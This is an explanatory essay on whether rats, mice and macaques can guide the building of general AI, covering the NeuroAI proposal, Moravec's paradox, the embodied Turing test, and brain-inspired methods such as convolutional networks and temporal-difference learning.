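# Rodents, mice and primates as model organisms for building general intelligence in AI: what they offer and their limits

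## The proposal to learn general intelligence from laboratory animals

Neuroscientists have long favoured rats, mice and monkeys as subjects. Some researchers think these animals can also guide efforts to build general intelligence in AI, meaning the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones, about as well as a person. The idea belongs to NeuroAI, which uses neuroscience to improve AI and AI models to study brains. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023), an article in *Nature Communications*, presents the proposal in a few sentences.

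They advise against starting from the most human abilities, such as abstract reasoning. In their view, the basic ingredients of intelligence are adaptability, flexibility and the ability to draw general conclusions from few observations. All of these already exist in some form in the brain circuits that animals use to sense their surroundings and move, which have evolved over hundreds of millions of years. From this, and from a similar remark by the roboticist Hans Moravec, they conclude that matching the perception and movement of animals would be most of the work on general AI, and that the remaining step to a human level would be considerably smaller. They call it good news that the larger part of the work can draw on "rats, mice, and non-human primates", because neuroscientists already hold large and fast-growing collections of data on these animals' behaviour and the brain activity that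 accompanies it.

The argument uses the rat because researchers have recorded so much data from it. By this reasoning, squirrels would serve about as well if laboratories had studied them for a century. The passage contains two claims, one about where the work lies and one about how useful the data is, and a reader can accept either without the other.

Twenty-seven people signed the article. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022), the preprint version, traces it to discussions after a 2020 conference at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Anthony Zador, who works there, conceived the article and wrote the first draft. The other signers include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and Matthew Botvinick and Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind. Others are experimenters who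 work with animals, among them Bence Ölveczky (rats), Anne Churchland (rodents), and James DiCarlo and Doris Tsao (monkeys). Thirteen of the 27 declared ties to companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta. The idea has support among both AI researchers and animal experimenters, but that is not evidence that it is right, and many of the signers work in the field that the article asks governments and industry to fund.

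### What a model organism is

A model organism is a species that researchers study closely because it is practical to study and they expect it to reveal something about other species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the term came into wide use in the 1990s with the genome sequencing projects. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health published an official list: mouse, rat, fruit fly, zebrafish, a frog, a roundworm, a social amoeba and baker's yeast. Later additions included a small weed, the chicken and the water flea, but no monkey. Scientists now use the term much more loosely, and in neuroscience it usually includes the macaque.

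Philosophers disagree about what justifies reasoning from one species to another. Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes at length, ask how many species a model organism can represent and which of their features. Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie emphasize background knowledge, such as how closely two species are related. Such knowledge is of little help to NeuroAI, because a mouse shares ancestors with a person but not with a computer program. Anyone who reasons from mouse to program has to argue instead that both face the same problem, such as finding food in an unfamiliar place, and that evolution's solution is worth knowing.

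AI safety researchers also use "model organism" for AI models that they have deliberately made flawed to study the flaw, as in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The psychologist Marc Coutanche rejects the term for any artificial neural network in *Reserve the term ‘model organism’ for biological systems* (2026), an opinion article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter.

### Why rats, mice and macaques

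Choosing a species for brain research means trading off what Jaramillo and Zador (2014), in *Mice and rats achieve similar levels of performance*, call experimental access and behavioural complexity. Animals whose neurons are easier to reach can usually do less.

Rodents are more accessible to laboratories than primates, first because they cost less. Jaramillo and Zador estimate that a monkey costs at least a hundred times as much as a rat, so a laboratory can train and record from many rats at once. The Wistar Institute in Philadelphia standardised its rats in 1906, which made the animals more alike and results easier to repeat, and guinea pigs, once a common choice, gradually became less common. Some of the appeal of rodents is accumulated habit. According to the essay *On model organisms*, cages, feed and trained staff are already available for mice, and a scientist who notices something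 odd in a mouse will often find that somebody has already identified the gene or protein responsible.

Researchers originally favoured rats. *Encore*, a review of animal models of stress and depression, attributes this to rats' better performance on learning tasks and to their size, which makes it easier to operate on them and implant devices such as electrodes. Genetic tools then shifted the preference to mice. In 1987 researchers published the first knockout mouse, in which they had disabled a chosen gene. By the count in *Rodent models in neuroscience research*, the share of neuroscience research that uses mice rose from about 20% in the 1970s and 1980s to around 50% by the 2010s. Hundreds of mouse lines now exist in which a chosen type of neuron carries an added gene. Some of these genes let researchers switch the neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, and see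 what the animal can no longer do.

Jaramillo and Zador tested the worry that mice might be too limited for interesting tasks by training ten rats and ten mice to categorise sounds. An animal poked its nose into a central port, heard a sound lasting a tenth of a second, then went left for a low sound or right for a high one to collect a drop of water. Every 300 trials the boundary between "low" and "high" moved without any signal, so the correct side for a sound centred on 7 kHz switched, and the animal had to work this out from its rewards. Rats reached 80% correct on the basic version in about 10 one-hour sessions and mice in about 18. After training, the two species were about equally accurate and adapted equally fast when the rule changed. The study covered only one task and a small group of animals from one strain per species, but it was a reasonable answer to the worry, and it helps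 to explain how a neuroscientist interested in flexible behaviour could be content with mice.

Macaques, the group of monkeys that includes the rhesus monkey, have the opposite profile. According to *Acclimatizing and training freely viewing marmosets for behavioral and electrophysiological experiments*, the rhesus macaque has been the most common primate in research on vision and eye movements for about fifty years, because it can learn complex tasks and its brain and behaviour resemble those of humans. Humans and other primates share sharp, colourful, three-dimensional vision, according to the review *A simpler primate brain*. *Connectivity reveals homology between the visual systems* estimates that about half of the macaque's cerebral cortex (the outer sheet of the brain) serves vision, compared with 20% to 30% of the human cortex. A macaque can also hold a small object between the tips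 of its thumb and index finger, a precision grip that the marmoset, a smaller laboratory monkey, lacks. *Non-human Primate Models to Explore the Adaptive Mechanisms After Stroke* reports that the macaque's motor cortex, and the nerve tract that runs from it to the spinal cord, are more like those of humans than are those of the other primates used in stroke research.

However, modern genetic tools work poorly in macaques, and each animal is so valuable that experimenters avoid risky new methods. The US government is also taking steps to stop using nonhuman primates in research, according to The Transmitter's *Animal models* pages.

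These brains differ greatly in scale. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) gives neuron counts that all come from one method, which turns brain tissue into a liquid, stains the nuclei of neurons and counts them in samples.

| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 71 million | 13 million |
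| Rat | 200 million | 31 million |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain because it comes from the brains of only four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that four brains can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, by Roberto Lent's group, points to 61 to 73 billion. Lent nonetheless defended the usual figure in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). The dispute hardly matters for comparing species, because even at 61 billion, a human brain would have about 860 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and nearly ten times as many as a macaque's.

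### Networks, rewards, imitation and recordings

AI researchers usually compare the brain with an artificial neural network, a program made of simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂, … from other units, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, w₁, w₂, …, and puts out f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where f is a fixed simple function. A training procedure sets the strengths by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting each strength slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A large language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict text.

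In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It receives a number as its reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. The mice and rats poking for water were learning in much the same way, and Zador and colleagues explain the resemblance by tracing the method to research on animal learning. Their example from AI is the video game Breakout, which programs learned to play better than people using only the pixels on the screen and the score.

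Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded behaviour. For example, if cameras have tracked a rat's joints as it walks, rears and grooms, a training procedure can adjust the network that controls a simulated rat until the simulated joints follow the same paths. AI researchers do not have to design a reward for each behaviour, but they do need recordings, which is one reason why well-filmed animals are useful to them.

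A neural recording measures the activity of neurons in a living brain, usually while the animal is doing something. Neurons signal mostly in brief electrical pulses called spikes, which a fine electrode can pick up from nearby cells. Alternatively, researchers can give the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active and watch them through a microscope. Both methods show how active each recorded neuron was at each moment, which researchers can compare with what the animal saw and did. Even a very busy neuron rarely fires more than 100 times a second, and a typical one in the cortex may fire less than once a second, so a useful recording needs many neurons, a long time, or both.

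### Target, source of mechanisms, yardstick

An animal can serve AI research in three different ways, and arguments about NeuroAI go wrong when people slide from one to another.

Researchers can use an animal as a target and try to build a system that does what the animal does. The clearest case is the embodied Turing test that Zador and colleagues propose, which an artificial animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the real animal's. Their examples are an artificial beaver that builds a dam and an artificial squirrel that jumps through trees. Only behaviour counts, so the artificial beaver could pass even if its controller worked unlike any real beaver's brain.

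Researchers can use laboratory animals as a source of mechanisms, building a way of computing found in the brain into a machine without trying to reproduce the whole animal. The standard example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats, which inspired convolutional networks, in which the same small detectors scan every part of an image. In MICrONS, a project launched by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, scientists mapped the wiring of a piece of mouse cortex and recorded the responses of its neurons, hoping to improve AI algorithms. The research roadmap *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) also starts from principles of brain function, such as sparse, event-driven computation, in which a unit does work only when a signal arrives.

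Researchers can also use measurements of an animal to score AI systems, including systems whose design isn't based on animals. Zador and colleagues suggest comparing artificial agents with recordings that cover much of a species' ethogram, the catalogue of its natural behaviours. Researchers can also compare internal activity by showing a network and a monkey the same pictures and measuring how well activity in one predicts activity in the other.

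The 2022 roadmap combines three uses of animals. Knowledge of each species defines the test, knowledge of its brain guides the design of the controller, and data on its behaviour are used to score the result. Combining them is efficient, but each use needs its own defence. If engineers built a robot that cooked and cleaned as well as a person without first building anything like an artificial rat, the case for the rat as a target would be much weaker, but a useful circuit from a mouse's brain would be just as useful. If a simulated rat moved just like a real one under a controller with nothing rat-like inside, it would hit the target but teach its makers little about mechanisms. Scoring systems against an animal is only worthwhile if systems that behave more like the animal are also better at something people care about.

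Different uses also favour different species. Researchers looking for mechanisms have good reason to prefer the mouse, because its genetics let them silence a single type of cell. The macaque is the natural choice for judging vision or the handling of objects. A first artificial animal could reasonably be modelled on the rat, which is cheap to film for hours and does many things that are hard for a machine.

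## The case for reaching animal-level ability first

The case for building an artificial rat before an artificial person is based on how long evolution took to produce rats and people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, came to this view after years of work on machines that could barely cross a room.

### Moravec's argument

*Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) describes the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera. It moved about a metre at a time, and a mainframe computed for about 15 minutes before each move. Crossing a large room took about five hours, as long as its batteries lasted. Robot arms had done little better. From about 1965, researchers gave programs a camera, an arm and a table with a few bright blocks, and the programs could sometimes, with luck, find a block and pick it up. These programs were larger and ran on faster computers than the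 first AI programs, which had played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people, almost on the first try.

This pattern, in which computers find hard what people find easy and the other way round, now goes by the name of Moravec's paradox. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) quotes the passage at length, including Moravec's explanation, which is evolutionary. Together with the conclusion that Zador and colleagues drew in 2023, the argument runs like this:

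1. Natural selection has been improving the perception and movement of animals for a very long time. Moravec dated the first multicelled animals to about a billion years ago; Zador and colleagues speak of more than 500 million years.
2. Abstract thought is new. Moravec's estimate was perhaps less than 100,000 years.
3. Abstract thought works only because much older and mostly unconscious knowledge of how to sense and move supports it. Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought".
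4. The longer natural selection took to produce an ability, the harder that ability is to build.
5. So most of the work on general AI lies in matching animals, and the step from there to a human level is considerably smaller.

The conclusion depends on the fourth line, which Zador and colleagues leave unstated, and much less on the exact dates. On the figures above, abstract thought has existed for about 0.02% of the time since animals began to sense and move. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) makes the same argument but counts from the appearance of modern humans, less than a million years ago. Even a full million years would be only 0.2% of that time.

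Moravec also argued that moving around promotes the evolution of intelligence. Plants, sponges and clams stay in one place and show no sign of it. An animal that travels keeps meeting new circumstances, and a wrong move can kill it, so selection favours flexible behaviour. The octopus is the best evidence for this. By Moravec's dating, its ancestors diverged from ours a billion years ago, before brains or eyes existed, yet a small octopus can learn to open a container of food. If intelligence arose separately in two lineages that move around, it seems less likely to have been a lucky accident in ours. Moravec concluded that mobile robots were the most likely route to the abilities AI most lacked, such as common sense and learning from the senses.

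### Dennett's iguana and Brooks's robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already made a similar proposal to AI researchers in a two-page commentary, *Why Not the Whole Iguana?* (Dennett, 1978). He suggested modelling a whole simple creature instead of one part of human thinking, such as chess. The creature and its habitat could be invented, as long as the creature had to see, move, eat and decide using a single system.

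The roboticist Barbara Webb later objected to inventing the animal. She models particular behaviours in real species, such as how a cricket steers towards a song, so her models can be checked against the animal. Noble and de Pinedo, in *Iguana modelling is not the only game in town*, agreed that modellers of made-up animals often have vague standards of success, but defended the practice. Their example is John von Neumann's self-replicating machine of the 1940s, which modelled no species. Von Neumann worked out that such a machine must use part of its own structure both as instructions to follow and as data to copy, several years before biologists found that DNA does this. The NeuroAI programme fits Webb's position because it relies on recordings from real animals. Dennett's argument alone gives no particular reason to choose a rat over an invented animal.

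From the mid-1980s, Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) applied this idea by building insect-like robots in layers (Jackson, 1999, *He saw that it was good*). The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things. A second layer sent it towards a target, but if an obstacle appeared, the lower layer took over until the way was clear. The robot kept no internal map and made no plan. Brooks explained his approach in a 1991 article, *Intelligence without representation*, and the philosopher David Kirsh replied in the same issue of the journal. Kirsh's reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), attributes to Brooks the claim that 97% of human activity runs without concepts, on mechanisms that people share with insects. Brooks thought that nobody would understand the other 3% properly without understanding the 97% first.

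Brooks planned to build artificial animals of increasing complexity before attempting a human. Bryson (2006), who joined his laboratory as a graduate student, lists the steps in *The attentional spotlight* as an insect, an iguana, a cat and then, if the cat went well, a human. Brooks had only reached the insect when he decided, during a sabbatical in 1992, to skip the rest. He later told Jackson that he would not live long enough to build a reptile and a small mammal first. His group instead built Cog, a humanoid head, arms and torso bolted to a base. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993) called this a "quantum leap" from mobile robots and justified it by the arrival of parallel computers with enough power. Dennett, who had advocated an artificial iguana, joined the project. His *Cog as a Thought Experiment* (1995) still described the method as evolutionary, "piling complexity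 on complexity", even though the team had skipped every stage between the insect and the human infant.

Cog did not get far towards a mind. Bryson says one difficulty was that interpreting sensory input takes a great deal of stored knowledge, and Brooks's design allowed each module almost no memory. Brooks abandoned the ladder for lack of time, so this history doesn't really test it, and the shortcut he took instead didn't work. The history does suggest that starting with insects is slow, since the first rung took most of a decade.

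### LeCun's cats and Sutton's squirrels

The best-known version of the argument compares AI to a cat and comes from Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the 2023 article. In May 2024, when another researcher warned that the world urgently needed to learn how to control AI much smarter than people, LeCun replied on X that researchers first needed some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He argued that language models lacked a cat's understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and ability to plan.

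*On logic and generative AI* reports a calculation that extends Moravec's point, which LeCun gave in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that year. The text used to train a large language model, which LeCun put at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second, the child has taken in 16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million, or roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. That is fifty times as much, most of it about the physical world. The arithmetic is correct, but children born blind get only a small part of that stream and still grow up able to talk and reason, so the number of bytes can't be what decides whether a child develops these abilities. LeCun kept his general view and left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds systems meant to learn how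 the physical world behaves.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, said in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He called language a small veneer on top, close to Moravec's wording in 1988, and pointed out that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. This view is consistent with "The Bitter Lesson", his 2019 essay against building human knowledge into AI. Sutton wants machines to learn as a squirrel does, from the consequences of their own actions, and has no interest in wiring them like a squirrel's brain.

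### The embodied Turing test

These people all agree on starting with an animal, but no one can measure whether a machine is "as capable as a cat". Zador and colleagues proposed the embodied Turing test as a measure. In Alan Turing's original test of 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the embodied version, the judge compares the behaviour of a living animal with that of an artificial one, which may be a robot or a simulation. Each species gets its own test because species have different abilities, and no single task would be fair to both a beaver and a squirrel.

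Zador and colleagues propose that AI development follow the order of evolution. Almost all animals move towards some things, such as food, and away from others, such as threats. Further abilities include combining sight with smell, telling food from danger, finding the way back to a place, weighing a possible meal against a possible predator, and handling objects precisely. Even worms have most of these abilities to some extent. The researchers therefore propose a series of increasingly difficult tests based on species that laboratories already study, starting with worms and moving through flies, fish and rodents to primates. Engineers would begin with simulated bodies that have realistic joints, muscles and tendons, and move to physical robots later. Other researchers have since built simulated rats using a similar approach. Because the work would need so much computing power, Zador and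 colleagues call for a shared facility, which they compare to a particle accelerator.

An artificial rat is a step towards general intelligence only if the work on it carries over to the next stage. Zador and colleagues think that once a system faithfully reproduces one species, adapting it to others, "and even to humans", may be straightforward, because animals quickly evolve new skills from a shared core when they move into new surroundings. They offer less evidence for this than for the rest of their argument. Animals that evolve new skills inherit a whole working body and brain, whereas a network trained to reproduce a rat's movements may have learned little except how rats move.

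The test measures how closely a robot's behavior resembles an animal's, which is only a stand-in for ability. A robot that found its way around a building better than any rat could would fail, because a judge could immediately tell it from a rat.

Human judges are also easy to fool. Zador and colleagues make this point about language models, whose fluency tempts people to credit them with a mind. The robot Cog had the same effect, though it was much simpler. Its cameras turned to follow anyone who came into the room, and Dennett found that this was unsettling even for people who knew how it worked. A judge who watches a simulated rat for a minute may be fooled as easily. That is a good reason to rely on the other method Zador and colleagues suggest, comparing the artificial animal statistically with long recordings of real ones.

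### Three things that animals do better

Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 and 2023 that AI lacked three abilities animals have: acting in the world, behaving flexibly and using little energy.

They illustrate the first with a chess program. It could beat any human, but no machine could reliably fetch the board from a shelf, put each piece on its square and play the game with its own hands. Nor could any machine build a nest, forage for berries or care for young. They suggest two principles from the nervous system that might help. In partial autonomy, lower levels of control keep working when the higher levels send no instructions. In amortised control, a slow planning process first works out a movement, and a fast reflex-like system gradually takes it over, as happens when a person learns to type.

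A mouse raiding a pantry night after night illustrates the same point over a longer period. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* calls the pursuit of long-term goals "the ultimate Moravecian challenge", because animals do it so readily that people overlook how hard it is. The essay compares this with computer vision, where researchers spent decades building separate programs for edges, shading and motion, expecting to combine them into a machine that could see, but got systems that failed on anything unfamiliar. It predicted similar trouble for agents built on language models and questioned whether one could be trusted even to submit a grant application through a government website. That doubt now looks misplaced for work done on a computer, since agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. But this progress doesn't show that AI can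 pursue goals as a mouse does, while feeding itself and avoiding predators.

Zador and colleagues use the video game Breakout to show how inflexible AI can be. A program that plays it better than people can fail completely if someone slightly alters the rules or changes a few pixels, because it has learned which pixels call for which action and nothing about balls and bats. They see the same weakness in self-driving cars, which might brake hard for a plastic bag and fail to anticipate that a crate could fall off the truck in front. Driverless taxis have since become common in several American cities, so this weakness was less absolute than it seemed, although their developers needed an enormous amount of driving data to achieve this. Animals, by contrast, are born with most of the skills they need or learn them from limited experience.

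Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, which Zador and colleagues say would power a small town for a day. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 14 megawatt-hours over 80 years, so training GPT-3 used as much energy as roughly 70 human brains use in a lifetime. The comparison favors the brain, because many people can use one trained model and the 20 watts leave out the long evolution that shaped the brain. GPT-3 is also several generations old. Still, the gap needs explaining, and Zador and colleagues give two explanations.

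One explanation for the brain's energy efficiency is its algorithm. Models like GPT-3 pass text forward through layers, while brains are full of loops in which earlier activity feeds back into later activity. Loops are well suited to anything that unfolds over time. AI researchers make little use of them, partly because they have no efficient way to work out which connection, many steps earlier, contributed to a good result, a problem that brains somehow solve. The other explanation is physical. A neuron uses several orders of magnitude more energy when it fires than when it is silent, and neurons are silent most of the time. Brains also work despite unreliable parts, as some synapses, the junctions between neurons, pass on only about one message in ten.

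Human brains do all this too, so the energy argument is a reason to study brains. It is a reason to study mice in particular only because researchers can record from them more easily. It does not support the idea that AI must reach animal-level ability before human-level ability.

### Whether general intelligence needs a body

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which grew out of an August 2025 workshop, Fellous and colleagues propose a bolder hypothesis, that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They define an embodied system as one that acts on its own, senses its surroundings, changes them and receives the results as new input. It also has a body with physical limits and an identity that lasts through time. The body may be simulated, so the hypothesis does not require robots.

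Proponents of reaching animal-level ability first give three reasons. First, every agent that people agree is intelligent has a body. Second, intelligence in a broad sense is whatever lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a complex and changing world, and many animals plainly have that. Third, there is no sharp break between the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees and the more advanced behaviour of humans.

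The argument from existing examples is weaker than it looks, because every agreed example of intelligence also eats, sleeps and has living cells, and few people would call those necessary. The second argument is nearly true by definition, since only something with a body can survive and reproduce in that sense. Fellous and colleagues also suggest that a body may be what turns "simulated" general intelligence, which they allow language models may already show, into the "actual" kind. It is hard to think of an experiment that would tell the two apart. A testable version of the claim is that systems trained through a body learn particular things, such as how objects respond to being pushed, faster or more reliably than systems trained on text and video.

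### What evolutionary time measures

Moravec's argument rests on the unstated assumption that the longer an ability took to evolve, the harder it is to build. Perception and movement have been evolving for about 5,000 times as long as abstract thought, but that doesn't make them 5,000 times as hard to engineer.

Natural selection was not directed towards reasoning. An ability may have appeared late because it didn't aid survival for most of history, or because it was useless without hands, speech or life in large groups. In that case, its date reflects when it became useful rather than how hard it was to evolve. The early part of the record is no better as a measure of difficulty. During those 500 million years, selection also acted on digestion, immunity and reproduction, which a robot doesn't need, and some abilities may have reached a good standard early and then hardly changed.

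Kirsh pointed out that people pass on knowledge through language far faster than genes can spread, and that this might explain why higher mental skills took such a "shockingly brief time" to develop. If so, the genetic change could have been small even though people went on to accumulate an enormous amount of knowledge. An AI system can take in much of that knowledge directly from text. Language models that prove theorems without ever having handled a physical object are therefore hard to reconcile with the view that AI must reach animal-level ability first.

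Kirsh's second objection was to the claim that thought grows out of sensorimotor skill. A robot that picks up Coke cans by looking for a streak of red and a shiny curved surface can't pick up a coffee cup, and adding a routine for cups doesn't help with the next object. To see that cans and cups are alike in the way that matters, the robot needs a more abstract description of both. Kirsh concluded that this requires internal representations, some of them concepts, and that nobody should expect them to appear after enough layers of insect skill.

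Defenders of the animal-first view can reasonably reply to the point about selection that perception and movement were always under selection, because animals in every generation had to find food and avoid predators. Hundreds of millions of years of that pressure improved both abilities, and the human brain inherited the improvements. Our ancestors then became capable of abstract thought in too short a period for natural selection to build much from scratch, so much of what it requires must already have been present in apes. A human brain has about 13 times as many neurons as a macaque's, and engineers know how to close a gap in scale.

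This seems right about brains, since the step from ape to human was small. But it is much weaker evidence about a machine that starts from something other than an animal brain, and the history of AI since Moravec wrote only partly fits the argument. Computers did master checkers and chess early, but those games have fixed rules and a small world. Conversation is also a recent human achievement, while animals have been recognising objects for hundreds of millions of years, yet machines learned to recognise objects in photographs years before they became good at conversation in the 2020s.

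*NeuroAI for AI Safety* offers a more practical defence. Evolution built complex abilities through a series of small additions, each of which worked, and repeating that sequence in an "evolutionary curriculum" for AI may be easier than reverse-engineering the finished human brain. This is a sensible research plan, and it doesn't assume that the time evolution took to produce an ability shows how hard that ability is to build. It assumes only that the sequence can work, as it did at least once. But there may be a shorter route, because engineers can start from text, video or an existing language model, and evolution could not.

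## The case for copying brain mechanisms instead of animal behaviour

A researcher who thinks AI can skip the stage of matching a rat's abilities may still want to copy mechanisms from a rat's brain, such as how it learns from delayed rewards. On this view, an animal's behaviour matters mainly as a clue to how its brain circuits produce it.

Supporters usually point to the history of AI. Zador's short history of the field, The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* (2024), begins with a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of neurons that carry out logic. That paper was the only work John von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for a computer. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb argued that brains learn at their synapses, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network that learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Neural networks still learn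 this way, so neuroscience has contributed something basic to them.

Zador also credits brain research with convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Zador traces dropout to the randomness of brains, and The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* traces it to synapses that fail to pass on signals. But when Geoffrey Hinton's group, which invented dropout, explained it in 2014, they compared it to sexual reproduction, which reshuffles genes so that each has to work with many different partners. People can easily notice a resemblance to the brain after a method is invented, so it helps to check credits like these for whether the biology or the engineering came first.

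### Cat vision and convolutional networks

In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel described "simple cells" in the visual cortex of cats. Each responded to light in one small part of the cat's field of view, and many responded most strongly to a bar at a particular angle. In 1962 they described "complex cells", which responded to a bar at the right angle anywhere in a somewhat larger area. This would happen if each complex cell combined the signals of several simple cells.

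The engineer Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a 1980 network called the neocognitron. One layer of units detected small patterns, and the next responded to those patterns even when their positions shifted slightly. Further pairs of layers detected larger patterns made up of the smaller ones. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this type to read handwritten digits using backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. With faster computers and more images, such networks came to dominate computer vision.

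Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from cats came about twenty years before Fukushima's network, and he drew on them deliberately. But Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, went back to the recordings and found that they contradict the feature that made these networks practical, which is using one set of detectors for the whole image. The cells responded to patches of the view that ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across and differed in shape, and some cells responded to one eye and some to both. Hubel and Wiesel later found that the patches grow larger away from the centre of gaze.

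Engineers took the layered layout from studies of cats and added the assumption that a detector is identical at every position in the image. This is false of cats, but it greatly reduces the number of connection strengths a network has to learn. For example, a detector that covers 5 by 5 pixels fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions on an image 28 pixels wide and 28 high. If each position had its own detector, the network would have to learn 576 × 25 = 14,400 connection strengths. With identical copies, it has to learn only 25.

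### Conditioning, temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Reinforcement learning has a longer history, in which experiments on animal behaviour came first, then an algorithm, then recordings from brains.

In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before a shock. When he then presented the noise together with a light before the shock, the rats learned little about the light. The noise already predicted the shock, so the light added no information. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained such results with a formula in which an animal changes its expectations in proportion to the difference between what happened and what it expected. Two electrical engineers, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, had published essentially the same rule for training machines in 1960, without using animal experiments.

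The Rescorla–Wagner formula treats each trial as a single event, so it has no account of what an animal expects from one moment to the next. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted to explain how animals learn and also to build machines that learn, and during the 1980s they developed temporal-difference learning. A learner using this method doesn't wait for the final outcome. It compares each prediction with the one that follows:

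δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the reward the learner expects from its current situation onwards, r is any reward it receives on the way to the next situation, and V(next) is the reward it expects from there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The temporal-difference error, δ, is positive when things turn out better than expected. The learner then adds αδ to V(now), where α sets how fast it learns.

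Suppose a light comes on for one second and goes off, and a second later a monkey receives juice worth 1. The monkey must learn two values, V(light) for the second when the light is on and V(wait) for the dark second that follows. Both start at 0. Let the discount factor γ be 1, so that delay doesn't reduce the juice's value, and let the learning rate α be ½. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the monkey expects nothing just before it.

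On the first trial, the only error comes when the juice arrives. It is 1 − 0 = 1, which raises V(wait) to 0.5. On the second trial, the monkey moves from a situation worth 0 to one worth 0.5 when the light turns off, and this error of 0.5 raises V(light) to 0.25. The juice is now half expected, so its error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and V(wait) rises to 0.75. On the third trial, the light itself produces an error for the first time, because it raises the monkey's expected reward from 0 to 0.25.

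| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the light goes off | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

The errors in each row add up to 1, the value of the juice. Training only moves the error from the juice back to the earliest sign that juice is coming. If the experimenter withholds the juice on the eleventh trial, the error at that moment is 0 − 0.999, or almost −1.

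In the early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from neurons in monkeys that release dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers. At first these neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the cue that predicted the juice and no longer at the juice itself. If the juice failed to come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised this pattern as the error signal in temporal-difference learning, an algorithm they already knew, and published the interpretation with Schultz in 1997. Without the algorithm, it was hard to explain why a neuron would stop responding to juice that the monkey still wanted.

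Gershman compares two of Sutton and Barto's publications on conditioning, from 1981 and 1990. Both drew on largely the same animal experiments, but only the 1990 one used temporal-difference learning. Gershman argues that if the experiments had been a powerful source of inspiration, the algorithm should have appeared in 1981. The difference was that by 1990 Sutton and Barto had worked out exactly what problem a learner has to solve. This is good evidence that the experiments alone weren't enough to produce the algorithm. But Sutton and Barto spent ten years trying to explain animal learning, and the comparison can't show whether they would have found the algorithm without doing so.

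More recent ideas have moved from AI to neuroscience. In 2017 AI researchers found that programs play video games better if they predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. One way to do this is to have many units, some of which react more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones, so that some predict high rewards and others low ones. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in this way. In 2022 a group at Harvard, also recording in mice, saw the dopamine signal move gradually from reward to cue, as in the table, which earlier recordings had mostly failed to show. Mice have been very useful for testing the algorithm, but this has helped neuroscience more than AI.

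### Replay in rats and in game-playing programs

The program that beat people at Breakout relied on experience replay. At each step, it stores the screen, the action it took, the change in score and the next screen. It then trains on steps picked at random from about the last million. Successive screens are nearly identical, so a network trained on them in order would keep adjusting to whatever was happening at that moment. Random sampling avoids this, and storing the steps lets the program learn from each one many times.

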